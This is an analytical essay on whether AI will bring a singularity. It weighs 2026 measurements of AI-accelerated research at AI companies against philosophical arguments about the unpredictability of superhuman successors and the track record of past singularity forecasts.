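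Neither scale is the true one. Hours mean something outside the test, but a task that takes ten times as long isn't necessarily ten times as hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely more difficult for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early exponential growth may have come from models moving quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range.

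An upward bend in the line on Epoch's index would be a clearer sign of stronger feedback, because it would mean the horizon was doubling more and more often. Epoch has found one such bend. In "AI capabilities progress has sped up", it estimates that the best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. But one new training method or higher spending could produce a single bend followed by a steady slope, without any machine improving its successor.

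Spending on AI has grown, and according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, more than tripling each year. AI progress may therefore resemble Moore's law, with rapidly growing inputs hiding a fall in what each unit of input achieves.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work. The figure is self-reported and based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

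How much AI speeds up research has to be measured separately from how much of the work it does. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic published a report in August that put the speedup at less than twofold, though still considerable. The central estimate in a private version was just below two. METR read that version and calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

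METR also spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen staff. It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main measure was Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, which includes unreleased models. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

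It is harder to say how much of this acceleration is due to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If progress now runs at twice the old pace and AI supplies 80 per cent of the increase, then without AI progress would run at 1.2 times the old pace. AI would therefore be multiplying the pace by about 1.7 rather than doubling it.

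METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. The index covers tasks that are easy to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's concern that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speedup. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the faster pace to spending and other inputs. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster.

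Anthropic has a safety threshold for when AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress in capabilities. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that, in a stock-market filing on 10 November, the company declared this threshold met. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The day before, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July.

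### A faster pace or a growing one?

Compounding of the kind Good described requires the pace of progress to keep rising, so a doubled pace alone is not enough. Suppose AI assistants raise a developer's progress from one unit a year to two. If the pace then stays at two, progress is faster but no longer accelerating. It keeps accelerating only if the extra progress produces better assistants, which raise the pace to three, then five, and so on.

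*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the difference as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. The number depends on how strong the feedback is compared with how quickly further progress gets harder. If each improvement leads to another half as large in the next development cycle, the number is 0.5 and the total is twice the original improvement. If each leads to another that is 1.1 times as large, the number is 1.1 and the improvements grow by 10 per cent per cycle. Progress can be rapid with a number below 1 if people supply enough ideas and money. It can also look ordinary for a while with a number above 1, much as the first nuclear reactor took minutes to double its output.

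*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by nine economists, sets a similar test. Acceleration is self-sustaining if AI systems can speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute. No developer has met that test in public, because none has stopped adding compute to see whether progress keeps accelerating. METR found that growth in compute did not speed up at Anthropic, but this is weaker evidence because compute could still have been growing at its earlier rate.

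Two of the nine economists summarised the paper in a research note for METR (2026). They are least sure how much the discovery of better algorithms speeds up as models become more capable. They list possible constraints, including shortages of data, compute and experiments, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They therefore cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and they describe their numerical estimates as "very loose". METR's later study of Anthropic found no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress within 12 months, although METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the work.

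### When only part of the work gets faster

Amdahl's law limits AI research as well as laboratory work. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 80 go on tasks that AI can do and 20 on everything else. If AI does its tasks 12 times faster, the project takes about 27 days, which is 3.75 times faster. Further improvement at those tasks adds little, because even if they took no time, the project would still take 20 days and be only five times faster.

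This may explain why individuals report much larger gains than METR found for the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that staff using Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these informal polls very little weight. But even a real 12-fold gain on work that originally took 55 per cent of the company's time would only double its overall speed. If the 26 per cent of research that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, research overall would be only 1.35 times as fast.

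The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found a similar gap in software. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. If coding originally took about 36 per cent of the time needed for a release, making it 2.8 times as fast would raise releases by 30 per cent. The lack of a corresponding rise in downloads suggests that demand for software is a further limit.

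Amdahl's formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but they may replace some of the slow work with work that has become fast. When code takes almost no time to write, a team can write ten versions of an analysis before running an expensive experiment, and perhaps learn enough to skip it. So the formula can explain why the gain is smaller than people hoped, but it can also underestimate the gain.

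OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a self-reported update from November 2026, estimates that agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The rate depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them, and 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models.

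Naam used company data to estimate how long a real task can be before an AI agent's success rate falls below 80 per cent. He got about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from Epoch's index gives lengths 33 and 41 times greater. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. This is some of the best evidence that METR's series overstates progress on ordinary research. However, researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate.

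AI models seem particularly weak at judgement. In its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, companies have improved models at coding and mathematics with training that depends on automatic checks, but such training is harder for tasks like choosing a research direction, where success may be unclear for months.

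### Small steps in training a language model

Small improvements have compounded in at least one documented case inside AI research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times faster in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. That averages about 4.4 per cent per step. If each step had instead added 4.4 per cent of the original speed, training would have become only 4.6 times faster.

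People made most of that progress. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement took about 16 hours of human work, worth around $2,500, with most of the time spent on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models a highly optimised version to improve, with a budget of up to $10,000. The models gained only 1 to 1.5 per cent, compared with the roughly 4 per cent that $10,000 would buy at the human rate. The estimate of human cost is very uncertain, and models released since then may do better.

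*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to an apple-picking robot that reaches only the low branches. A new robot can produce an impressive harvest in its first week just because it has not picked those branches before. For the harvest to keep growing, the robot's reach has to rise faster than it strips the tree. One burst of improvements after a new model's release is therefore weak evidence of compounding, and a series of equally good bursts from successive models would be much stronger evidence.

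### From assistants to successors

All these measurements concern systems that people direct. METR's view, as summarised by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, is that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Amodei wrote on 30 November that models cannot yet build their successors without human help, but could do so "in the near future".

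We can also learn almost nothing about lifespan from the measurements. The time horizon usually rises because a developer has released a new model, not because an old one has kept learning. Any compounding so far has happened across successive models and in the people and data around them. This supports the idea that successors could improve from one version to the next, but we can't infer from it whether a single mind could keep improving for centuries.

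We also can't extrapolate the measured speedups to a time when no people are involved. If AI did 80 per cent of the work infinitely fast, the whole would be five times faster. If it did 99 per cent, the whole would be 100 times faster, so the last few per cent matter far more than the first 80. Today's modest speedup could become very large if machines take over the remaining human tasks, or stay modest if those tasks prove hard to automate or physical experiments limit the pace.

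So forecasts based on nearly the same data can differ widely. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop better AI systems, less than a year away. Naam, looking mainly at ordinary tasks inside OpenAI and Google, sees a gap between forecasts and reality that widens every month. Naam's evidence is closer to real research, but it describes AI assistants working with human colleagues, and thezvi's conclusion depends on AI no longer needing them.

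For now, people also decide when one generation of models may start work on the next. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. A 14-day wait would lengthen a two-month development cycle by about a quarter, but would double one that had shrunk to two weeks.

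## Does very large change mean change that cannot be foreseen?

Vinge's argument that we cannot foresee what our successors will do starts from evolution. Natural selection works through trials in the real world, and animals often adapt no faster than this. Humans can run trials in their heads, which Vinge thinks lets us solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would, in his view, differ from us as radically as we differ from the lower animals. Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come within a century.

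He thinks science-fiction writers were the first to notice the problem. Writers who tried to work out in detail what technology might do could once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead. By 1993, he says, their most careful extrapolations led to a near future they could not know, and even an empire of a few planets seemed to belong to the post-human era.

The comparison with natural selection is about speed, so it gives us a reason to expect a lot of change soon, but not a reason to think we could not foresee it. For that, Vinge needs the comparison with animals, which is about understanding. The philosopher David Roden argues in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism* (2010) that, if this analogy holds, we could no more understand a being from after the singularity than a rat could understand justice, number theory or public transport.

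### Are we like rats?

In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open discussion followed. Hanson objected that animals fail to understand us because they can hardly think abstractly, whereas humans have language and general theories, including theories of how minds work. He argued that we should be able to grasp the general nature of a mind far more capable than our own, though perhaps slowly, as Vinge put it when he summed up the objection.

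Human slowness could matter a great deal. A person with a pencil and enough paper can in principle follow any computer program step by step. But at one step a second, they would need more than 300,000 years to follow one second of work by a computer that does ten trillion calculations a second, Moravec's figure for a human brain. Even after checking every step, they might not see what the calculation was for.

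Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He still had the intuition that superhumans would be unknowable, but he had come to find a tamer picture more plausible. In this picture, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human mind, while its unconscious parts gave it extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge thought we could imagine such a creature fairly well. He also made the milder claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". In *Singularity – Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) found it hard to object much to that claim.

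Part of the disagreement was about definitions. Roden calls Vinge's hypothesis "anti-prognostic" because any future we could anticipate would not count as a post-singularity future. It is then true by definition that nobody can see past the singularity, but we learn nothing about whether one will happen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) had written in a mailing-list post, *Re: Black Goo*, that a singularity defined this way is relative to the observer. If he could make some meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, there would be no singularity for him, even if computing power exploded around him.

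Another contributor to the same mailing list argued that a posthuman whose actions he could predict would be no different from a wind-up toy. In *Re: The Singularity*, Hanson replied that there is "a vast region of predictability" between a toy and something incomprehensible. If he is right, we have to ask which predictions would fail and how soon.

### Large changes that are easy to project

The size of a change does not make it unpredictable. Someone who assumed in the early 1970s that the number of components on a chip would double every two years would have been roughly right for the next 50 years, even though that meant an increase of more than 30 million times. Small changes can also be impossible to foresee, such as a shift of a few hundred votes that decides a close election.

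Exponential growth does magnify mistakes, though. If the doubling time had been two and a half years instead of two, the number of components on a chip would have doubled only 20 times in 50 years instead of 25, growing by a factor of about a million. The forecast would have been too high by a factor of 32. It would have been much closer on the date, since chips would have reached the predicted number of components 12 and a half years late.

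A more serious problem is that we do not know how strongly progress speeds up further progress. Growth curves that are hard to tell apart at first can end up very far apart if this feedback is slightly stronger in one of them. So the amount of change could be unforeseeable, but only because we do not know which curve we are on.

Even a perfect forecast of the number of components on a chip would have left out most of what people wanted to know. It would have given the amount of change and its direction, towards smaller and cheaper components. But it would not have shown which discoveries would keep the trend going, what people would invent using the chips, or what it would be like to grow up with a phone that can answer almost any question.

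The successors' experience of life is probably the hardest of these to foresee. Roden mentions Vinge's suggestion that a superintelligent machine might have no awareness of itself as a lasting subject of experience. We may be quite unable to imagine such an existence, but we could still predict some things about the machine, such as its need for energy.

### Popper's argument

A better argument that particular discoveries are unpredictable does not require superhuman minds. The philosopher Karl Popper made it in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which attacked the belief that history follows laws that let us foretell its course. What people know strongly influences what happens to them. But no scientific method can predict how our knowledge will grow, because a method that gave us the content of a future discovery would give us the discovery itself. In Popper's words, "we cannot anticipate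 today what we shall know only tomorrow." He concluded that we cannot predict the course of history to the extent that it depends on future knowledge.

Popper claimed to have proved that no predictor, whether a human scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. Roughly, a predictor trying to foresee a later discovery has to do the work that leads to it, so the answer comes too late to count as a prediction. He thought the same was true of a whole society of predictors.

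If he is right, human science has always been unpredictable in this way. People in the 10th century could not have foreseen the technology of the 20th, even though their brains were as good as ours. Successors would also be unable to foresee their own discoveries, however intelligent they were.

The argument has limits, which Popper partly acknowledged. He accepted that social scientists can predict some things, such as what will happen to an economy under given conditions. We can also predict that someone will make a discovery, even if we don't know what it will be. A doctor may be confident that researchers will find the gene behind an inherited disease long before anyone knows which gene it is.

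Popper's proof is also about predicting oneself, so it does not rule out prediction by an outsider. A much faster mind might know what human scientists will discover next year because it has already made the same discovery. We could not predict the faster mind's discoveries in this way. This gives Vinge some of the asymmetry he wanted, but it comes from the difference in speed rather than from our being like rats.

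### Ten years of research in one

Suppose that forecasts about some technology hold for as long as it takes to do ten years of research at today's pace. After that, unforeseen discoveries have changed the field too much. If successors do research ten times as fast, they will get through the ten years' worth in one calendar year, so the prediction horizon falls from ten years to one:

horizon in calendar years = years of research a forecast survives ÷ speed-up

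If discoveries came ten times as fast, human forecasters would be no less skilled, but their forecasts would go out of date ten times as quickly. Someone who could once see ten years ahead could now see only one, though that year would still feel like ten to a mind that thought ten times as fast as ours.

If the pace of research starts at today's level and doubles every year, the first ten years' worth takes about three years and the next ten about eleven months. Each further ten years' worth takes less time, but the time never reaches zero, so forecasting does not suddenly become impossible on a particular date. For that to happen, successors would have to complete an infinite amount of research by a fixed date, as in the most explosive growth equations. Vinge says he never meant that anything would become infinite.

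William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could cause a speed-up of about this size, bringing a century of technological progress within a decade or less. They imagine the last hundred years happening in ten. At that pace, the bombing of Hiroshima would have come eight months after the discovery of nuclear fission, instead of six years and eight months. Governments that still worked at human speed would have very little time to respond to one discovery before the next.

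MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless list problems they expect such a period to bring, including new weapons of mass destruction, dictatorships that rely on AI and a race for resources in space. They think people should start preparing for some of these now. Their list is a long-range forecast of kinds of problem, though not of particular inventions. They would have little reason to make such a forecast if they thought a tenfold speed-up made everything unforeseeable.

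The formula applies only where forecasts fail because of new research. Faster research will not stop astronomers from predicting eclipses centuries ahead, and it may not shorten the horizon for political forecasts, which mostly fail for other reasons. Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected thousands of predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner report that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out.

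But five years is not a universal limit. In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues published results for forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, some of them 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also declined faster on some topics than on others.

Technology may be easier to forecast than politics. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) examined forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 and rated their overall accuracy as quite high. Such forecasts tend to describe general capabilities, which are easier to predict than specific devices. The period also had no sudden tenfold speed-up in research. We therefore cannot tell from these studies how many years' worth of research a typical forecast stays accurate for, and the figure of ten is only an illustration.

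### Successors that no longer depend on us

Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, gives a different reason for thinking that we cannot know what posthumans will be like before they exist. He defines them by their independence, not their intelligence. He treats humanity as a system made up of people and everything that both depends on the system and contributes to it, including farm animals, mobile phones and toothbrushes. A posthuman is something that has left this system through technical change, or a descendant of something that has. AI systems do not yet qualify, because people build and maintain them and supply their power.

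Many technologies could lead to a disconnection, and they may have little in common. According to Roden, the only sure way to show that a technology is feasible is to build a working prototype. But once people have a prototype of something that could leave the human system, a disconnection may be about to begin. He therefore thinks it plausible that a disconnection would be "diachronically emergent", meaning that nobody could infer the result from the starting conditions without letting the process run. Only the first disconnection would be unpredictable in this way, because people could then use what they had observed to predict similar ones.

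Roden moves too quickly from not knowing whether a technology will work to not knowing what it would do. His own example of an unproven technology is controlled nuclear fusion, but engineers already know that a working fusion power station would produce heat and electricity. We can also predict something about posthumans from his definition, since a being that no longer depends on the human system must be able to get energy, repair itself and reproduce without human help.

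Roden's argument also applies to fewer successors than Vinge's does. Artificial researchers might learn a thousand times faster than we do and transform the world, yet still rely on people to run their power stations. They would not be posthuman by Roden's definition, so his argument would give us no reason to call them unpredictable.

Roden does not think that posthumans would be incomprehensible in principle. That would require a fixed limit on understanding that was essential to being human, and he denies that humans have any such essence. The technology that produced posthumans might also produce intermediate beings able to talk to both humans and posthumans. But he accepts that people who stay as they are might find posthuman thought too powerful or too strange to interpret, even if that limit is not essential to being human.

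### Predicting the result but not the moves

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues on logical grounds in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) that no person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence. He reasons that a person who could predict these decisions could also make them, and so would be as intelligent as the machine. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

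This rules out predicting every decision, but it may still be possible to predict most of them. A child who has worked out noughts and crosses plays it as well as any superintelligence could. People can also predict decisions they could not have made themselves. A poor chess player can predict a chess program's next move by running an identical copy of it, provided the program does not choose at random, though this method would not work for a successor that nobody has built yet.

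Yampolskiy concedes that people might do better than chance at predicting a superintelligence. He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the amount of surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence. He also notes that the developers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know which moves it would make and could predict only that it would try to win.

Yudkowsky uses chess to argue that we can know a good deal about minds better than our own. You can't predict exactly where a much stronger player will move, because if you could, you could play equally well yourself. But you can predict that you will lose, and that prediction becomes more reliable as the gap in skill grows, even though the moves become harder to predict. Against an opponent rated 800 Elo points higher, the expected odds are about 100 to 1, so a player who always forecast defeat would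 be right about 99 per cent of the time.

To make such a forecast, we have to know what the stronger player wants. We know this in chess, but we might not know what our successors want. A discussion that Yampolskiy quotes suggests that we could still infer something. If we found an alien machine with superconducting cables, we could guess that they carried electrical power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals need many of the same means, such as energy.

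We also have to know that no opponent is equally strong, because when two players are evenly matched, we cannot predict the winner from their skill. If Moravec is right that the Exes will compete with one another, the strongest might easily defeat any human, but we could not say which of them would win or what the world would look like afterwards.

A chess program is also confined to a board. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) says that a novice cannot imagine everything a powerful program might do in the game, but does know that it will not overturn the board. A successor that acted in the wider world would have far more options. The laws of physics would still restrict it, and at the singularity discussion in 1998 Michael Nielsen recommended using them to rule out possible futures. For example, even a very intelligent agent could not turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry.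 But there may be physics that we do not know, and ruling out a few acts still leaves a vast number that the successor could perform.

Some systems are predictable as a whole but not in detail. Yampolskiy cites Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who studied cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some automata, the only way to find the exact state of every cell is to run the automaton, but Israeli and Goldenfeld found simpler systems that reproduced the large-scale behaviour of some of these. Whether a civilisation of successors would also be simpler on a large scale is an open question.

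### Knowing the destination

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, argues that predictability does not always decline with time. It may be very hard to predict where a traveller will be an hour into a journey, but easy to predict that she will have arrived after five hours. Predictability is also a matter of degree. If we can rule out even one scenario, or give reasons to think one more probable than another, the future is not completely unforeseeable.

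Bostrom describes a possible destination in his "Technological Completion Conjecture". He conjectures that, unless research effectively stops, people or their successors will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He compares research to pouring sand into a box. Where we pour determines where the piles build up first, but if we keep pouring, the box fills. On this view, we can foresee some distant capabilities by asking what physics allows, without knowing who will achieve them or how. In 1903, for example, the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published calculations showing that rockets could reach space, more than half a century before one put a satellite into orbit.

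If the conjecture is true, faster learners would make part of the future easier to foresee. If research went ten times as fast, we could not predict particular discoveries as far ahead, but the predictable end point would come sooner, just as a traveller who goes ten times as fast arrives after half an hour instead of five hours.

Bostrom does not claim that the conjecture must be true. It would be false if nobody ever developed some physically possible technology, whether because it was too difficult or for some other reason. Successors also might not use every capability they had, so we might be able to predict that they could travel to other stars without knowing whether they would go.

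In his contribution to the 1998 discussion, Bostrom made bolder predictions. He expected a superintelligence to start colonising space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He thought that if there were several competing agents, economic theory would explain some of their behaviour. He also pointed out that humans would create the first superintelligences, or become them, and so could influence their values. Since powerful beings can shape the world as they want, we would know a lot about the future if we knew those values.

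This last argument offers the most promising way to predict how successors would behave, but it works only if their makers know what values they have given them and those values survive generations of redesign. Even perfect knowledge of an agent's values would not be enough if rivals could stop it from getting what it wanted.

### The promise of immortality

Krüger lists the elements that Vinge and Kurzweil use to define the singularity. One is that nobody can predict what happens after it, and the next is that it enables human immortality. But if nobody can predict anything that happens after the singularity, nobody can justifiably claim that it will enable immortality.

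The objection is good, but Krüger's list combines two authors who hold slightly different views. Kurzweil writes that we find it "difficult to see beyond the event horizon of the historical Singularity", not impossible. He then makes many predictions about what lies beyond it, including that superhuman intelligence will colonise the whole universe. This is consistent, but it makes his comparison with a black hole misleading, because an outside observer can see nothing beyond an event horizon.

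Vinge has more to explain, because he supports the strong claim that superhumans would be unknowable but also makes a sweeping prediction about the world after the singularity. He recalls suggesting, possibly through one of his fictional characters, that any goal would then be attainable if a human could state it and objectively measure success, though he accepts that some clear goals would remain out of reach. He is more cautious about what will happen to humans. He counts extinction among the possibilities, and says that to live for a million years he would have to become something much greater than he is.

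Humans could become immortal only if someone developed the means, such as a way of copying a mind, and whoever controlled the means let humans use them. Bostrom's conjecture gives some support to the prediction that someone will develop the means, if copying a mind is possible at all. Whether successors would let humans use them depends on what successors choose to do, which Vinge thinks we cannot predict. Anyone who says that successors will be too strange for us to understand cannot be confident either that they will be generous to us or that they will destroy us.

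### A weaker claim

Vinge's milder claim, that progress would become less understandable than in the past, is less vulnerable to these objections than the strong one. A more precise version is that if successors speed up research, human forecasts of particular discoveries, and of how successors will use them, will go out of date in fewer calendar years. This version allows for known physical limits and for capabilities we can foresee without knowing how they will be achieved. It would be wrong if research became ten times as fast and forecasts of new inventions still held for as many years as they do now.

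On this version, it still makes sense to think about what comes next. Vinge preferred to compare several scenarios and look for early symptoms of each. He thought one symptom of an approaching singularity would be lasting unemployment caused by technology, rather than jobs moving from one industry to another. He wrote that if the transition is gradual, speculating about superhumans is "a matter of life and death".

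The weaker claim depends on how fast successors learn and whether their discoveries are new to us, but hardly on how long they live. Longer lives might make the future easier to foresee. A mind that kept the same aims for a thousand years would probably be more predictable than 40 generations of humans, each with ideas of its own. A mind that redesigned its aims during that time would lose this advantage.

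## Have the forecasts held up, and is the claim a religious hope?

The proponents also put dates on what they expected, and some of those dates have passed. Good made the earliest of these forecasts in 1965, when he wrote, in a passage that Vinge quotes, that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, and even in late 2026 no machine far surpassed people at every intellectual activity, and Amodei thought that models still needed human help to build their successors. Good was probably overconfident, because the AI programs of 2000 were so far from what he described. But one miss does not prove that his estimate was unreasonable, since he claimed only a better-than-even chance.

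Vinge gave two versions of his forecast in the same paper. In the abstract, he predicted that humans would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He presented the paper at the end of March 1993, so the thirty years ran out about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. In the main text, he acknowledged that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so he committed to a range, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030.

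The first version is hard to judge because "the means" could include chips and methods that nobody had yet put together in the right way. The second is clearer and stays open until the end of 2030. Vinge also expected that, if he was wrong, computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate enough of the design work. Processor clock speeds did stall around 2005, but the cause was heat. Manufacturers kept raising performance by running more processors in parallel, so the sign Vinge described did not appear.

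### Moravec's robots

Moravec made the most detailed forecast, with a decade for each of four generations of robot:

| Years | Class | Instructions per second | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | Reptile | 1 billion | Moving around and handling everyday objects |
| 2010–2020 | Mammal | 30 billion | Learning from its own successes and failures |
| 2020–2030 | Primate | 1 trillion | Rehearsing tasks in simulation |
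| 2030–2040 | Human | 3 trillion | Reasoning and understanding language |

Computer hardware has advanced faster than Moravec forecast. He estimated the whole brain's computing power at ten trillion calculations a second. Sony's PlayStation 5, a games console from 2020, performs about that many, though the comparison is loose because its graphics chip does simple arithmetic in parallel. He expected the supercomputers of 2025 to perform a hundred trillion calculations a second. El Capitan, the fastest that year, performed more than ten thousand times as many.

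Robots have developed more slowly than Moravec predicted. He expected the more advanced robots of the 2020s to watch someone do a task and then do it themselves, and he thought their predecessors might become the largest industry on earth. The best-known household robot of the 2000s was the Roomba, which only vacuumed floors. In late 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for a humanoid home robot, but it planned to have human operators guide the machine remotely through chores it had not learned. This robot is closer to Moravec's first generation than to his third. He was right that mobile robots would be used in factories and warehouses, and that developers would test robots' behaviour in simulation before trying it in the physical world.

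Software abilities arrived in a different order from the one Moravec predicted. He expected robots to see and move well long before they could reason, and reasoning to come from programs that prove theorems in symbolic logic. By 2026, language models could write working programs and hold long conversations, but they had learned mainly from text and most had no body. Moravec had himself observed that reasoning might be easier than seeing and moving, and this observation has held up much better than his timetable. He explained that seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and abstract thought over perhaps less than a hundred thousand. In 1993, his university had two computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but robotics could offer only an unreliable machine for moving the pieces.

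### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil has made far more forecasts with specific dates than the others. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes those in his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, among five famous cases. Volunteers who checked his forecasts for 2009 found about half right and half wrong. Kurzweil was right that wireless connections would replace many cables, but wrong that people would dictate most of their text to computers. When Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, the volunteers rated more than half of the forecasts false, so Kurzweil did noticeably worse forecasting twenty years ahead than ten.

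According to Krüger, the same book predicted that affordable personal computers would match the human brain by about 2023. Whether they did depends on which estimate of the brain's computing speed we use. Moravec estimated 10 trillion calculations a second, and Kurzweil estimated 20,000 trillion. A graphics card that cost about $1,000 in 2023 did about 50 trillion, five times Moravec's estimate but only a four-hundredth of Kurzweil's. Counting the less precise arithmetic that neural networks use would narrow the gap with Kurzweil's estimate but not close it.

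Two of Kurzweil's forecasts fall due in 2029. One is that a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a computer from a person in typed conversation. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, cite this as a forecast that is already easy to check. They also mention that Alan Turing expected a 30 per cent pass rate by 2000, which was about 25 years too early. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time after five-minute conversations. Kurzweil has bet on a harder version with two-hour interviews, but his date looks much more plausible now than when he chose it. The other forecast is that hardly anyone will still work in manufacturing, farming or transport. This will almost certainly fail, because about a quarter of the world's workers were in farming in the early 2020s.

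Some of Kurzweil's forecasts are nearly impossible to score. Krüger reports that in 1990 Kurzweil expected a computer to develop consciousness between 2020 and 2070, but scientists have no accepted test for consciousness. Kurzweil later dated the singularity to 2045 and predicted that the non-biological intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence, but there is no agreed unit for measuring this.

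Krüger contrasts Kurzweil with Moravec and Minsky, who grew more cautious with age and came to expect superhuman AI no earlier than 2050. Writing in 2021, Krüger treats Kurzweil's refusal to tone down his forecasts as typical of a prophet. Language models have since made Kurzweil's confidence look more reasonable, and Moravec and Minsky may turn out to have been too cautious.

This mixed record fits Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between "grind" and insight. Grind is progress through a lot of hard work and money, and people predict it fairly well. They are much worse at predicting when someone will have a new idea. Chips improved mostly through grind. An argument that goes straight from faster chips to human-level AI assumes that no further insight is needed, and according to Armstrong and Sotala, forecasters often don't give reasons for this assumption.

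### Immortality just in time

In 1993, Pattie Maes of MIT gave a talk in Linz, Austria, called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who was there, she had looked for everyone who had publicly predicted that people would upload their minds, and found that each predicted date matched the year the predictor would turn 70. Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) reproduces his account. Kevin Kelly generalized this into a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, named after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. According to this law, people tend to predict that a welcome technology will arrive at the latest date they could still expect to be alive.

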